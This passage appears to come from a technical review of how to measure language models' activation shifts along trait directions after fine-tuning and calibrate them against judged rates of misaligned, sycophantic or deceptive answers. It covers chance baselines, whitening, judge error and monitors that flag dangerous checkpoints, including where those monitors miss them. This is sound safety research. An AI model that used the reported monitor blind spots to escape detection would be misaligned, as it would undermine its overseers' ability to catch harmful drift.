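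The choice of unit can change which model ranks higher. Drake and Eberstadt used rank-32 LoRA to fine-tune the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The raw shift was larger in the instruction-tuned model (8.8 against 8.1), but the cosine was larger in the base model (0.15 against 0.11). The difference in raw shift is too small to trust, since repeating the training with other seeds changed the shifts by more than 1.

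Ha and colleagues use a different cosine, between the trait direction and the activation itself, and report how much it changes. This change can have the opposite sign from the shift. In the two-number example, the mean activation moved from (1, 2) to (4, 3) and the trait direction was (0.6, 0.8). The activation's cosine with the direction falls from 0.98 to 0.96, although the shift is +2.6, because the activation also became longer. A paper that reports "cosine similarity with the trait" therefore needs to specify which vector it compared with the direction.

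### Dividing by the length of the activations

To compare shifts across models, Nghiem and colleagues divide each shift by the length, or norm, of the starting model's mean activation. Their four models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their norms span an 80-fold range. With a range that wide, a shift of 2.6 could be 26% of an activation of length 10 or 0.3% of one of length 800.

Even on a common scale, equal shifts can correspond to different behaviour in different models. When Nghiem's team fine-tuned its models on reckless advice about extreme sports, the seven trait shifts had a combined length of about 0.57 times the starting norm in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.23 times in Mistral 7B. Yet Mistral gave misaligned answers slightly more often (26.4% versus 22.2%). This may be because a few large activation values unrelated to the traits make up much of the norm in some models. The team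 fitted a separate monitor for each of the four models, so the same relative shift can predict a different rate of misbehaviour in each.

### What a random direction would score

A shift along a trait direction is only informative if it is larger than the shift along an arbitrary direction would be. The chance level is easy to derive when every direction is equally likely. Take a random direction of length one in a space with $n$ dimensions. The squares of its $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates are alike on average, so each square averages $1/n$. Now rotate the axes so that the drift lies along the first one. The cosine between the drift and the random direction is then simply the first coordinate, so

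$$\text{average of } \cos^2 = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{typical size of } \cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives the 0.014 mentioned earlier for 5,120 dimensions, and 0.017 for the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B. Random cosines average zero because positive and negative values cancel, but a single one is typically about this far from zero.

The observed shift can then be expressed as a multiple of the chance level. In Drake and Eberstadt's comparison, the multiple is about 7.5 for the fully fine-tuned model and 12 for the LoRA model. This multiple is the drift cosine times $\sqrt{n}$, so it ranks fine-tunes of one model in the same order as the cosine does. It is more useful for comparing models with different numbers of dimensions.

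The calculation is too optimistic for real models, whose activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Drifts and trait directions both tend to lie along the directions of high variance, so they can overlap without being related. If two unrelated vectors both have variance $\lambda_i$ along dimension $i$, the average squared cosine between them is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}$$

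With equal variances, this reduces to $1/n$. But if 50 of 5,120 dimensions had a hundred times the variance of the others, the typical cosine would be about 0.07 instead of 0.014, and a cosine of 0.17 would be only about 2.4 times chance. Drift can be far more concentrated. For each of Nghiem's four models, five directions accounted for at least 96.9% of the variation in drift across 12 fine-tunes. If a trait direction also lay within those five dimensions, its typical cosine with an unrelated drift there would be about 0.45.

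The chance level therefore has to be measured. One way is to extract directions for unrelated concepts by the same method and see how far the model moved along them. Drake and Eberstadt did something similar with a model that had been fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The projection of its weight changes onto the misalignment direction was 2.4, only slightly more than the 2.0 for a sentiment direction. They discarded this measurement as inconclusive and relied on the activations, where the corresponding figures were 9.5 and 2.6.

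Nghiem and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for their monitor by replacing the seven traits with seven other concepts, such as formality, humour and verbosity. The monitor then missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 43.9% when they used seven random directions. Ordinary concepts were therefore a slightly tougher baseline than random directions, but both performed far worse than the original traits.

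A matched harmless fine-tune provides another baseline. Over five training seeds, Drake and Eberstadt's rank-32 LoRA shifted the instruction-trained model by an average of 7.9 units when trained on insecure code and 0.4 when trained on secure code, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each case. The gap between the averages is about six standard deviations. This comparison is more informative than expressing the shift as a multiple of the shift along a random direction, because it accounts for the effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

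### Whitening

Whitening corrects for uneven variance by rescaling the activation space so that activations vary equally in every direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together, whitening multiplies every vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. The cosine between two vectors $a$ and $b$ becomes

$$\cos_{\text{white}}(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma^{-1} b}}$$

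Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, almost entirely because both have a large first coordinate, which is the one that varies most. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is zero.

The effect can be almost as large in real models. Drake and Eberstadt extracted one misalignment direction from a model trained on bad financial advice and another from a model trained on reckless sports advice. Whitening reduced the cosine between the two directions from 0.57 to 0.04, so most of the apparent similarity came from uneven variance in the activation space. The misalignment directions in the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B stayed more similar after whitening, with their cosine falling from about 0.80 to 0.31. These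 cosines all compare two trait directions. The drift cosines of +0.17 and −0.10 come from unwhitened activations, so uneven variance may have contributed to them too.

Whitening is also sensitive to errors in the estimated covariance matrix, which has about 13 million distinct entries for 5,120 dimensions. These errors matter most along directions where activations hardly vary, because whitening stretches those directions the most. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one. Drake and Eberstadt varied the amount of shrinkage tenfold, and the whitened cosine between the directions from insecure code and bad medical advice stayed between 0.27 and 0.29. Comparisons between fine-tunes should all use the starting model's covariance matrix, because otherwise the unit would change along with the model.

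### When trait directions overlap

Researchers who measure several traits can mistake one change for several. Suppose the directions for sycophancy and honesty have a cosine of −0.5, and fine-tuning moves the activations 10 units along the sycophancy direction. The shift is then +10 for sycophancy and −5 for honesty. Both numbers come from the same movement, so the −5 is not separate evidence that the model became less honest.

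Overlap of this size is normal. Nghiem and colleagues' seven directions form two groups. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) mostly point in similar directions, with an average cosine between 0.24 and 0.38 depending on the model. Sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence tend to point away from the first group, and the average cosine across the two groups is between −0.20 and −0.45. The most strongly related pair in each model has an absolute cosine between 0.50 and 0.66.

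*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes personality directions built by Chen's method as "approximately orthogonal", or nearly at right angles to each other. But it also reports that the directions for "nervous" and "careless" are positively correlated, perhaps because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive.

The Gram matrix $G$ makes it possible to correct for overlap. It lists the cosine between every pair of trait directions, with ones on the diagonal. If the drift consists of an amount $c_j$ along each direction $d_j$, plus movement perpendicular to all of them, the measured shifts $s$ and the underlying amounts $c$ are related by

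$$s = Gc, \qquad c = G^{-1}s$$

In the example with sycophancy and honesty,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ -5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correction recovers the 10 units of sycophancy and removes the apparent change in honesty. It also prevents double counting. The squared shifts add up to 10² + 5² = 125, more than the drift's squared length of 100, but the corrected total, $s^\top G^{-1} s$, is 100.

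Nghiem and colleagues instead multiply by $G^{-1/2}$, which expresses the drift along perpendicular axes. In the example, this gives coordinates of about 9.7 and −2.6. Their combined length is the correct 10, but the change is still spread over both coordinates, so this version suits studying the overall pattern of drift better than attributing it to one trait.

One weighted combination of the seven shifts accounted for 85% to 99.6% of the variation between fine-tunes of the same model. Overlapping directions can produce such a pattern by themselves, so the team checked whether overlap explained it. When they replaced each real drift with a random one of the same length, the leading combination's share reached 64% to 78% at the 95th percentile, at least 16 points below the real figures. After the Gram correction, the leading combination still accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation. Fine-tuning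 therefore seems to move these models mainly along one mixed axis, and the seven shifts are far from independent evidence.

Unlike raw shifts, the corrected amounts depend on which traits are in the set. Adding an eighth direction that overlaps with honesty would change the amount assigned to honesty, even if the drift and the honesty direction stayed the same.

Ha and colleagues instead removed from each of their three empathy directions the part that the other two could account for. A change purely along one original direction then has no component along the cleaned versions of the other two. But the cleaned directions still overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the directions for interpreting someone's feelings and for asking them questions went from −0.45 to +0.45. With only two directions, the sign always flips because each cleaned direction is perpendicular to the other original.

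Removing the overlap between two directions can also remove part of the trait itself. If a model's concept of harmlessness includes honesty, the part that the two directions share belongs to both. Cosines also don't fully predict how steering towards one trait affects another. Ha's directions for asking questions and for responding emotionally were almost perpendicular in Llama, with a cosine of +0.08, but steering towards asking questions lowered the emotional score by 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 2, perhaps because questions took up space in the reply that emotional words would otherwise have filled.

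## Measuring the behaviour and calibrating the shift against it

Calibrating an activation shift means comparing it with how often fine-tuned models show the trait, so any error in measuring the behaviour carries over into the calibration.

### From questions to a rate

The choice of questions, the number of answers to each, the judge and the threshold can all change the expression rate even when the model stays the same.

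The questions must be able to elicit the trait being measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares the eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues with a benchmark of 3,202 items on eight behaviours. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, although they had become more discriminatory. Across 104 fine-tuned models, the eight-question rate explained only 43% of the variance in sycophancy and 28% in deception. Calibrating a sycophancy shift therefore requires questions that invite flattery or agreement.

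Questions about the training topic are a poor test of a general disposition. If a model trained on reckless financial advice gives more of it, that shows only that the model learned its narrow task. When Nadaf excluded answers on the training topic, one model's misalignment rate fell from 33.7% to 22.6%.

Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so sampling more of them adds less information than asking new questions. With $n$ answers in total, $m$ per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers to the same question, the sample is worth about

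$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sampled 150 answers to each of eight questions, or 1,200 in all. If $\rho$ were 0.2, these would be worth about 39 independent answers, whereas ten answers to each of 120 questions would be worth about 430. In Nadaf's main experiment, 2,100 answers to 83 questions gave a rate of 27.7% with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. That is about three and a half times as wide as the interval for 2,100 independent answers.

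The rate also depends on details of the scoring. Gupta and colleagues rescored one model's answers and found that 26.9% were misaligned if the alignment score had to be below 30, but 42.0% if a score of exactly 30 also counted. This can happen when a judge's scores cluster on a few values. More than four fifths of the scores that Nadaf's judge gave one set of answers were either 20 or 30.

One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives 20 a probability of 60% and 30 a probability of 40%, the score is 24. With this method, Gupta's team got 32.7% under both rules. But the method works only if the judge produces each score as a single token. Nadaf's judge produced one digit at a time, so the method would have recorded a coherence score of 85 as 8 and rejected every answer as incoherent.

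Changing the judge also changes the measured rate. On identical answers from another model, Gupta's team measured 3.7% with GPT-4o mini and 8.0% with GPT-5 mini. Coarser conclusions can be more stable. Nghiem and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on which of 36 fine-tuning runs were dangerous. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) compares models before and after a further stage of training. Misalignment fell in over 96% of the runs whichever cut-off was used, but the average fall grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points as the cut-off rose from 20 to 40. A calibration should therefore use the same judge, rubric and cut-off throughout.

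Judges also make mistakes that matter most at low rates. If a judge catches a share $s$ of the misaligned answers and correctly passes a share $c$ of the others, a true rate $p$ appears as

$$p_{\text{measured}} = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of misalignment caused by examples in the prompt, reports $s = 0.851$ and $c = 0.989$ against human labels. In one condition, people marked 31.3% of answers as misaligned. The formula predicts that the judge would mark 27.4%, and the judge marked 27.5%. For a model that never gave a misaligned answer, the formula predicts that the judge would still mark 1.1%.

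### Which answers to count

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Twenty are incoherent, ten are refusals, 14 are misaligned and 56 are acceptable. The expression rate then depends on the denominator:

| Answers in the denominator | Rate |
|---|---|
| All answers | 14/100 = 14% |
| Coherent answers | 14/80 = 17.5% |
| Coherent answers that are not refusals | 14/70 = 20% |

Researchers use all three denominators. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* divides by all answers, so that the experimental condition cannot change which answers count. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* divides by coherent answers for behaviours such as helping to make weapons, where refusing is the right response. For sycophancy and deception, it also leaves out refusals, because they contain nothing to compare with a reference answer. Nghiem's team leaves out refusals, incoherent answers and answers made up of code.

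The choice between measuring misalignment over all answers and over coherent answers only matters most when a model starts to break down. In Nadaf's steering experiment, 98.1% of answers were coherent at a strength of 0.30, and the misalignment rate over all answers was 45.4%. At 0.50, only 4.7% were coherent. The rate over all answers fell to 5.4%, but 87.4% of the coherent answers were misaligned, so the lower rate does not show that the model recovered.

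Fine-tuning can reduce coherence too, although it didn't in Nadaf's models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points. A rate calculated only from coherent answers then covers fewer answers, and those may be unusual. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, discard an evaluation if at least 25% of the answers are degenerate, for example nonsensical or highly repetitive.

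A coherent wrong answer can also result from lost ability. A model that has lost factual knowledge may appear to hallucinate more without any change in its disposition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore flags models whose scores on knowledge, maths and instruction-following tests fall by more than five points while misalignment rises. Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest rise in misalignment, lost 6.7 points.

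### Mean scores and fixed answers

Averaging the judge's scores avoids the cut-off. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) did this for 213 fine-tuned models in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. Their judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. They averaged the ratings within each category of harm and subtracted the original model's average.

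A mean can register changes that a rate misses. These are Nadaf's results for the steering strengths at which almost all answers stayed coherent:

| Steering strength | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 94.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 90.9 |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 79.9 |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 61.5 |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 38.8 |

Between the first two strengths, the mean score fell by three points while the rate hardly changed. But a mean of 60 could come from uniformly mediocre answers or from a mixture of good and terrible ones. Gibberish also lowers the mean, so mean scores need a coherence check, just as rates do. For example, adding a random vector at a strength of 0.75 left no coherent answers and gave a mean alignment score of 21.

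A third approach needs no sampling or judging of new answers. The researcher prepares a misaligned answer $y^m$ and an aligned answer $y^a$ to each prompt $x$, then calculates how probable the model finds each one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* uses the average log-probability per token, so that long answers are not penalised:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad S = q(y^m \mid x) - q(y^a \mid x)$$

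The preference shift is $S$ after fine-tuning minus $S$ before it. A preference shift of 0.448 means that the misaligned answer gained a factor of about 1.6 per token relative to the aligned one. The paper reports these results for its three test models:

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference shift, 50 pairs of answers | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Preference shift, 10 other pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
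| Misaligned answers when generating freely | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |

The financial model ranks first every time, but its lead of more than seven percentage points in generated answers corresponds to a lead of only 0.006 on the ten other pairs. The paper warns that the preference shift does not directly estimate the rate of misaligned answers. All the fixed answers came from the medical model, so they may be less typical of what the other two would write. A fixed answer can also become a thousand times more likely and still be too unlikely to appear in a sample.

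The difference can also grow because the aligned answer became less likely, perhaps after a harmless change in style. Nadaf therefore tracks the log-probabilities of the two answers separately where possible. His measure, which uses total instead of average log-probabilities, rose by about 39.5 after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 35.0 after fine-tuning on the same kind of code presented as educational. The judged rates were instead lower for insecure code, at 1.8% to 5.2%, than for educational code, at 4.5% to 8.0%, although the intervals overlapped widely. Log-probabilities can detect small changes when almost no generated answers are misaligned, but they cannot replace the expression rate in a calibration.

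### Floors and ceilings

An expression rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, but an activation shift has no such limits. If the original model never gives misaligned answers, moving it further from misalignment cannot lower the rate. A large negative shift like the −16.1 that Drake and Eberstadt measured after full fine-tuning would then not be visible in the model's behaviour.

Test models often have the opposite problem, because researchers train them until the trait is obvious. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. If a model is already at 98%, even a much larger activation shift could raise its score by only two percentage points.

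Tang's team also added the hallucination vector to the activations during fine-tuning, which is supposed to reduce how much of the trait the model learns. Hallucination expression stayed above 96% in all three models up to a strength of 1.25. Most of the fall in compliance with harmful requests had already happened by that point, so the intervention had clearly changed the models. The tendency to hallucinate may have weakened too, but the score was so close to its maximum that it would have changed little. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

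The correction for different starting rates in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* divides the change by the headroom, the most the rate could have risen:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

This matters for behaviours such as deception, which the original models already showed in 46% to 70% of cases. However, a high starting rate magnifies errors. An error of two percentage points in the final rate changes $\Delta$ by 0.05 if the model starts at 60%, and by 0.2 if it starts at 90%. The formula is also asymmetric, since $\Delta$ can never exceed 1 when the rate rises but is −4.5 when the rate falls from 90% to 45%.

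### The probit scale

For models fine-tuned from the same original, the headroom formula only subtracts one constant and divides by another, so it cannot straighten a curve that flattens at both ends. The probit transform can do this by replacing a rate $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

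One reason to expect a straight line on this scale comes from a simple model of the judge. Suppose the degree of sycophancy varies between answers according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, and the judge marks every answer above a fixed threshold. If each unit of activation shift $s$ moves the whole distribution up by $b$, then

$$p = \Phi(a + b\,s), \qquad \Phi^{-1}(p) = a + b\,s$$

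where $a$ gives the rate at a shift of zero. The following invented calibration has this shape:

| Activation shift | Sycophancy rate | Rise from previous row | Headroom score | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | | 0.00 | −2.05 |
| 2 | 16% | 14 points | 0.14 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 50% | 34 points | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 84% | 34 points | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 98% | 14 points | 0.98 | 2.05 |

Each step adds two units of shift, but the rate rises by 14, 34, 34 and 14 percentage points. On the probit scale, the rate rises by close to 1 at each step. The line $\Phi^{-1}(p) = -2 + 0.5s$ fits well and predicts a rate of about 31% for a new model with a shift of 3. A straight line fitted to the rates themselves would predict 37% for that model. It would also predict impossible rates of −2% at a shift of 0 and 102% at a shift of 8.

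The activation shift is more informative about behaviour in the middle of the curve than at the top. One more unit of shift raises the predicted rate from 50% to 69% in the middle, but only from 97.7% to 99.4% at the top.

Mukherjee and colleagues used the probit scale to relate how often a model shows a trait on its training topic to how often it does so on other topics. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers and obtained nearly straight lines for all 14 main pairs of topics, with each line explaining at least 90% of the variance ($R^2 \geq 0.9$). This supports using the scale to compare two rates, but it doesn't show that an activation shift is linear on the same scale.

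Nadaf's steering results come closer to testing that. From a strength of 0.15 upwards, the rates in the table above are −2.75, −1.59, −0.85 and −0.12 on the probit scale. The last two steps are almost equal (0.74 and 0.73). The first is larger (1.16), but the lowest rate is based on about two misaligned answers out of 700. However, steering adds a chosen vector directly, and fine-tuning may produce a different curve. If training makes a model sycophantic about half the topics in the question set and leaves the rest unchanged, the rate will level off near 50% and no probit line will fit.

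Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite probit value. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore replace $k$ positive answers out of $n$ with

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{k + 0.5}{n + 1}$$

The result then depends on the sample size. No positive answers out of 100 gives a probit of −2.58, while none out of 1,000 gives −3.29. In the invented calibration, that gap would correspond to about 1.4 units of shift, even if both models were identical. Sampling noise on the probit scale is also larger at extreme rates. With 200 independent answers, the standard error is about 0.09 at a rate of 50% and about 0.20 at 2%. Fitting the curve to the counts of positive and negative answers is therefore better than fitting an ordinary regression to the transformed rates, because it gives the noisier points less weight.

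### Carrying out the calibration

Before training any models, the researcher fixes the trait direction, layer, prompts and unit used to measure the shift, and the questions, judge and cut-off used to measure the rate of the behaviour. Choosing the layer afterwards to best fit the measured rates would make the calibration look more accurate than it is.

The next step is to train models with graded doses of the trait. One way is to vary the share of trait-showing answers, such as 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%, while keeping the questions and the number of training steps the same. Kaplan's series of medical fine-tunes used this approach. A small share of sycophantic answers might already push the rate close to its ceiling, so a pilot run can help find doses that give intermediate rates. Each dose needs several random seeds to show how much the shift and the rate vary by chance.

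The calibration should also include harmless fine-tunes, because their measured rate of misalignment is not always zero. Gupta's team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and the judge marked 5.9% of the coherent answers as misaligned. The rate was 4.5% for a model fine-tuned on harmless answers with a scatological theme.

The best controls use the same questions as the harmful data. Nghiem's team had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question in a dataset of reckless sports advice, then trained separate models on the safe and reckless answers. The models trained on reckless answers gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with at most 0.46% for those trained on safe answers. Including both kinds of model in a calibration shows how much of the activation shift comes from learning about the topic.

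The researcher then fits a curve to the shifts and rates and uses it to predict the rates of models left out of the fit. Leaving out seeds tests whether the curve holds when the same training is repeated. Leaving out whole datasets is a harder test, because the new data may move the activations differently. Nghiem and colleagues fitted their monitors on three harmful or partly harmful datasets and one of ordinary maths problems, with three seeds each, and tested them on three other datasets. A linear model missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit curves, missed 1.8%. Both used seven trait shifts at once, so the gap may reflect interactions between traits as well as curvature.

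The calibration models also have to cover the range of rates the researcher wants to predict. When Nghiem's team refitted the monitors without any of the harmful-advice datasets, the monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Removing the sports dataset as well raised this share to 68.0%, because it was the only remaining dataset that had made all four models dangerous.

Researchers should report how far the predicted rates are from the true rates, as well as how well the two correlate. Predictions of 10%, 20% and 30% for models whose true rates are 20%, 40% and 60% correlate perfectly but are only half the true values. Even an accurate calibration curve may give inaccurate predictions for models trained with a different method.

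### Statistical traps

Taking many checkpoints from one training run makes a dataset look larger than it is. Nghiem's 468 test checkpoints came from only 36 runs, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. The team therefore estimated uncertainty by resampling whole runs, which gave a 95% interval of 5.8% to 29.6% for the linear model's miss rate of 16.6%. Treating the dangerous checkpoints as independent would have given a narrower interval of roughly 12% to 22%.

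Comparing checkpoints from the same run can also produce a correlation that has little to do with the trait. During harmful fine-tuning, the shift and the misalignment rate both tend to grow with the number of training steps, and almost anything else that increases during training will also correlate with the rate. Comparing the final checkpoints of different runs avoids this problem.

Pooling fine-tunes of different original models can create a correlation. Suppose three fine-tunes of model A have shifts of 1, 2 and 3 and all show a trait 10% of the time, while three fine-tunes of model B have shifts of 7, 8 and 9 and all show it 40% of the time. The shift doesn't help rank either model's fine-tunes by how often they show the trait, but the pooled correlation is 0.96.

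Pooling data from different models can also hide a correlation. Suppose shifts of 1, 2 and 3 in model A correspond to behaviour rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, and model B has the same rates at shifts of 10, 20 and 30 because its activation vectors are longer. The correlation is perfect within each model but only 0.42 across all six points. Researchers should therefore plot and fit each model separately before pooling.

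A good pooled fit may not predict a new model well. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted its rates from the others, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. For one pair of topics, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

Finally, testing only extreme models inflates the correlation. If the probit of the rate rises by $b$ per unit of shift, the shifts have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, then

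$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, equal numbers of models at shifts of 2, 4 and 6 give a correlation of 0.63. Spreading them over 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 raises it to 0.82, and using only 0 and 8 raises it to 0.89, although the relationship and the scatter are the same each time. A comparison of original models with strongly trait-tuned ones, such as Tang's (4–34% and 89–100%, respectively), would have this last design. It could produce a high correlation even if the shift could not rank models in between.

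## How closely the shift follows behaviour across fine-tuned models

The case for using the activation shift began with Chen and colleagues, who reported a correlation between shifts along persona vectors and changes in behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues call that study the closest to their own, and Drake and Eberstadt compare their experiments with its methods, but neither paper gives the size of the correlation.

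An independent test needs other models and other training data. It also needs to compare the shift along a trait direction with cruder measures, such as how far the activations moved overall, because models that have changed a lot may misbehave more regardless of the direction of the change. If so, the trait direction would add nothing to the overall distance.

### Predicting misalignment in 36 runs

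Nghiem and colleagues ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They fine-tuned each model on seven datasets with rank-16 LoRA, using 1,000 examples and three seeds per dataset, and saved 13 checkpoints from each run.

Four of the datasets were for fitting the monitors: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths problems, and a mostly harmless mixture in which a few answers comply with harmful requests. The other three were for testing them: number sequences with negative associations, risky financial advice, and subtle misinformation on medicine, law and security. The fitting data came to 624 checkpoints from 48 runs, and the test data to 468 from 36 runs.

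The team measured behaviour by asking every checkpoint 72 questions and sampling one answer to each. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, which means at least five of the 72, and 217 of the 468 test checkpoints met this cut-off. For a model with a true rate of 6%, the measured rate has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the labels of checkpoints near the cut-off depend partly on chance.

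The main monitors, one for each model, predict the misalignment rate from the seven trait shifts and flag a checkpoint if the prediction is above 6%. The team also fitted monitors to other inputs for comparison:

| Input | Method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait shifts | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait shifts | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
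| Shift along "evil" | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Shift along "evil" | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Length of the whole drift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Nghiem's team followed Chen's method for the "evil" direction, using 1,000 pairs of answers per model and the prompts and filter that Chen's team had released.

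The linear monitor for "evil" comes closest in the study to testing a single raw shift. Its only input is the shift, so the monitor can only rescale that value and add a constant. Within one model, it therefore ranks checkpoints exactly as the raw shift does, provided a larger shift predicts more misalignment. Its AUROC of 0.939 pools all four models, so this figure also depends on how comparable the scores from the four fitted lines are.

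The same monitor missed only eight dangerous checkpoints but flagged 64 of the 251 safe ones. With the same input, the random forest missed 32 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21 safe ones, and its AUROC was nearly the same. The linear version's low miss rate therefore results mostly from where its line happened to cross 6%.

### What the other directions add

A monitor that applied a random forest to the shifts along seven traits made nine mistakes in 468 checkpoints. Several shifts can do better than one partly because they separate models that look alike along a single direction. Two of the Llama runs ended at almost the same point along the main axis of drift, but their shifts along the seven traits differed, and one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

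The linear monitor ranked checkpoints no better with seven traits (0.936) than with "evil" alone (0.939). The extra directions helped only when the method could also fit curves and interactions between traits.

The choice of directions also seems to matter more than their number. Nghiem's team removed traits one at a time, using only the fitting data to decide which to drop. Honesty was the last one left, and a random forest using honesty alone missed 2.8% of the 217 dangerous test checkpoints. A set of three traits (harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness) missed 63 of them (29%), including every dangerous Llama checkpoint. The team had also chosen this set from the fitting data, where its worst result was better than that of any other set of three.

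The full monitor's accuracy of 98.1% is probably optimistic for unfamiliar data, because two of the three test datasets consist of harmful advice, as does the medical dataset used for fitting. In a harder check, the team left out each of the four fitting datasets in turn. The monitor's balanced accuracy, which gives dangerous and safe checkpoints equal weight, was only 71.7%. With the medical advice left out, it missed 85% of the dangerous medical checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

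In most of these tests, the monitor's ranking of checkpoints was more robust than its threshold for flagging them. Rebuilding the directions from paraphrased prompts barely changed the AUROC (0.984) but raised the share of dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed from 1.8% to 8.8%. The difference was more extreme in the experiment on reckless and safe sports advice. The linear monitor for Mistral scored every dangerous checkpoint above every safe one (AUROC 1.000) but still flagged all 45 safe checkpoints. The one for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.993 but missed all eight dangerous checkpoints.

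### Drift length without a direction

In the table, the length of the drift, which uses no trait direction, had a higher AUROC than the shift along "evil" (0.959 against 0.939). The difference is small for a test with only 36 independent runs. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Nghiem's team measured the shift along "evil" on 20 prompts and its seven trait shifts on 115. Still, a researcher who only wanted to rank these checkpoints could have done so at least as well using the length of the drift instead of the evil direction.

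The distance that the activations moved predicted misalignment much better than training loss (AUROC 0.763) or the overall size of the LoRA weight change (0.760) did, so not everything that changes during training is equally predictive.

The test data made drift length look like a good predictor, though. All 24 advice runs eventually became dangerous, and all 12 runs on number sequences stayed safe. With 13 checkpoints per run, 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from the number sequences, which hardly moved the models. The other 95 came from the advice runs before they crossed 6%, mostly early in training when the drift was still short. Harmless fine-tuning can move a model a long way and leave it well-behaved, but none of the test runs did this.

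Another reason length and shift often agree is that the shift equals the length of the drift times the drift cosine. If every checkpoint of a model had the same positive cosine, shift and length would rank the checkpoints identically, so a direction can add information only when the cosine varies. In Llama and Gemma, nearly all the datasets moved the seven trait shifts along almost the same axis, which left little variation for a direction to capture.

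The monitors based on random directions and on ordinary concepts missed 43.9% and 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 24.0% for length. The full drifts therefore can't all lie along one line. If they did, each random direction would register a fixed fraction of the drift and should work about as well as length. Measured across all the dimensions of the activations, the main axis of drift accounts for only 37% to 78% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. A random direction picks up some of the remaining variation, much of which probably reflects the topic or format of the training data. The seven alignment traits seem to pick up less of it, or to pick up parts that do correlate with misalignment.

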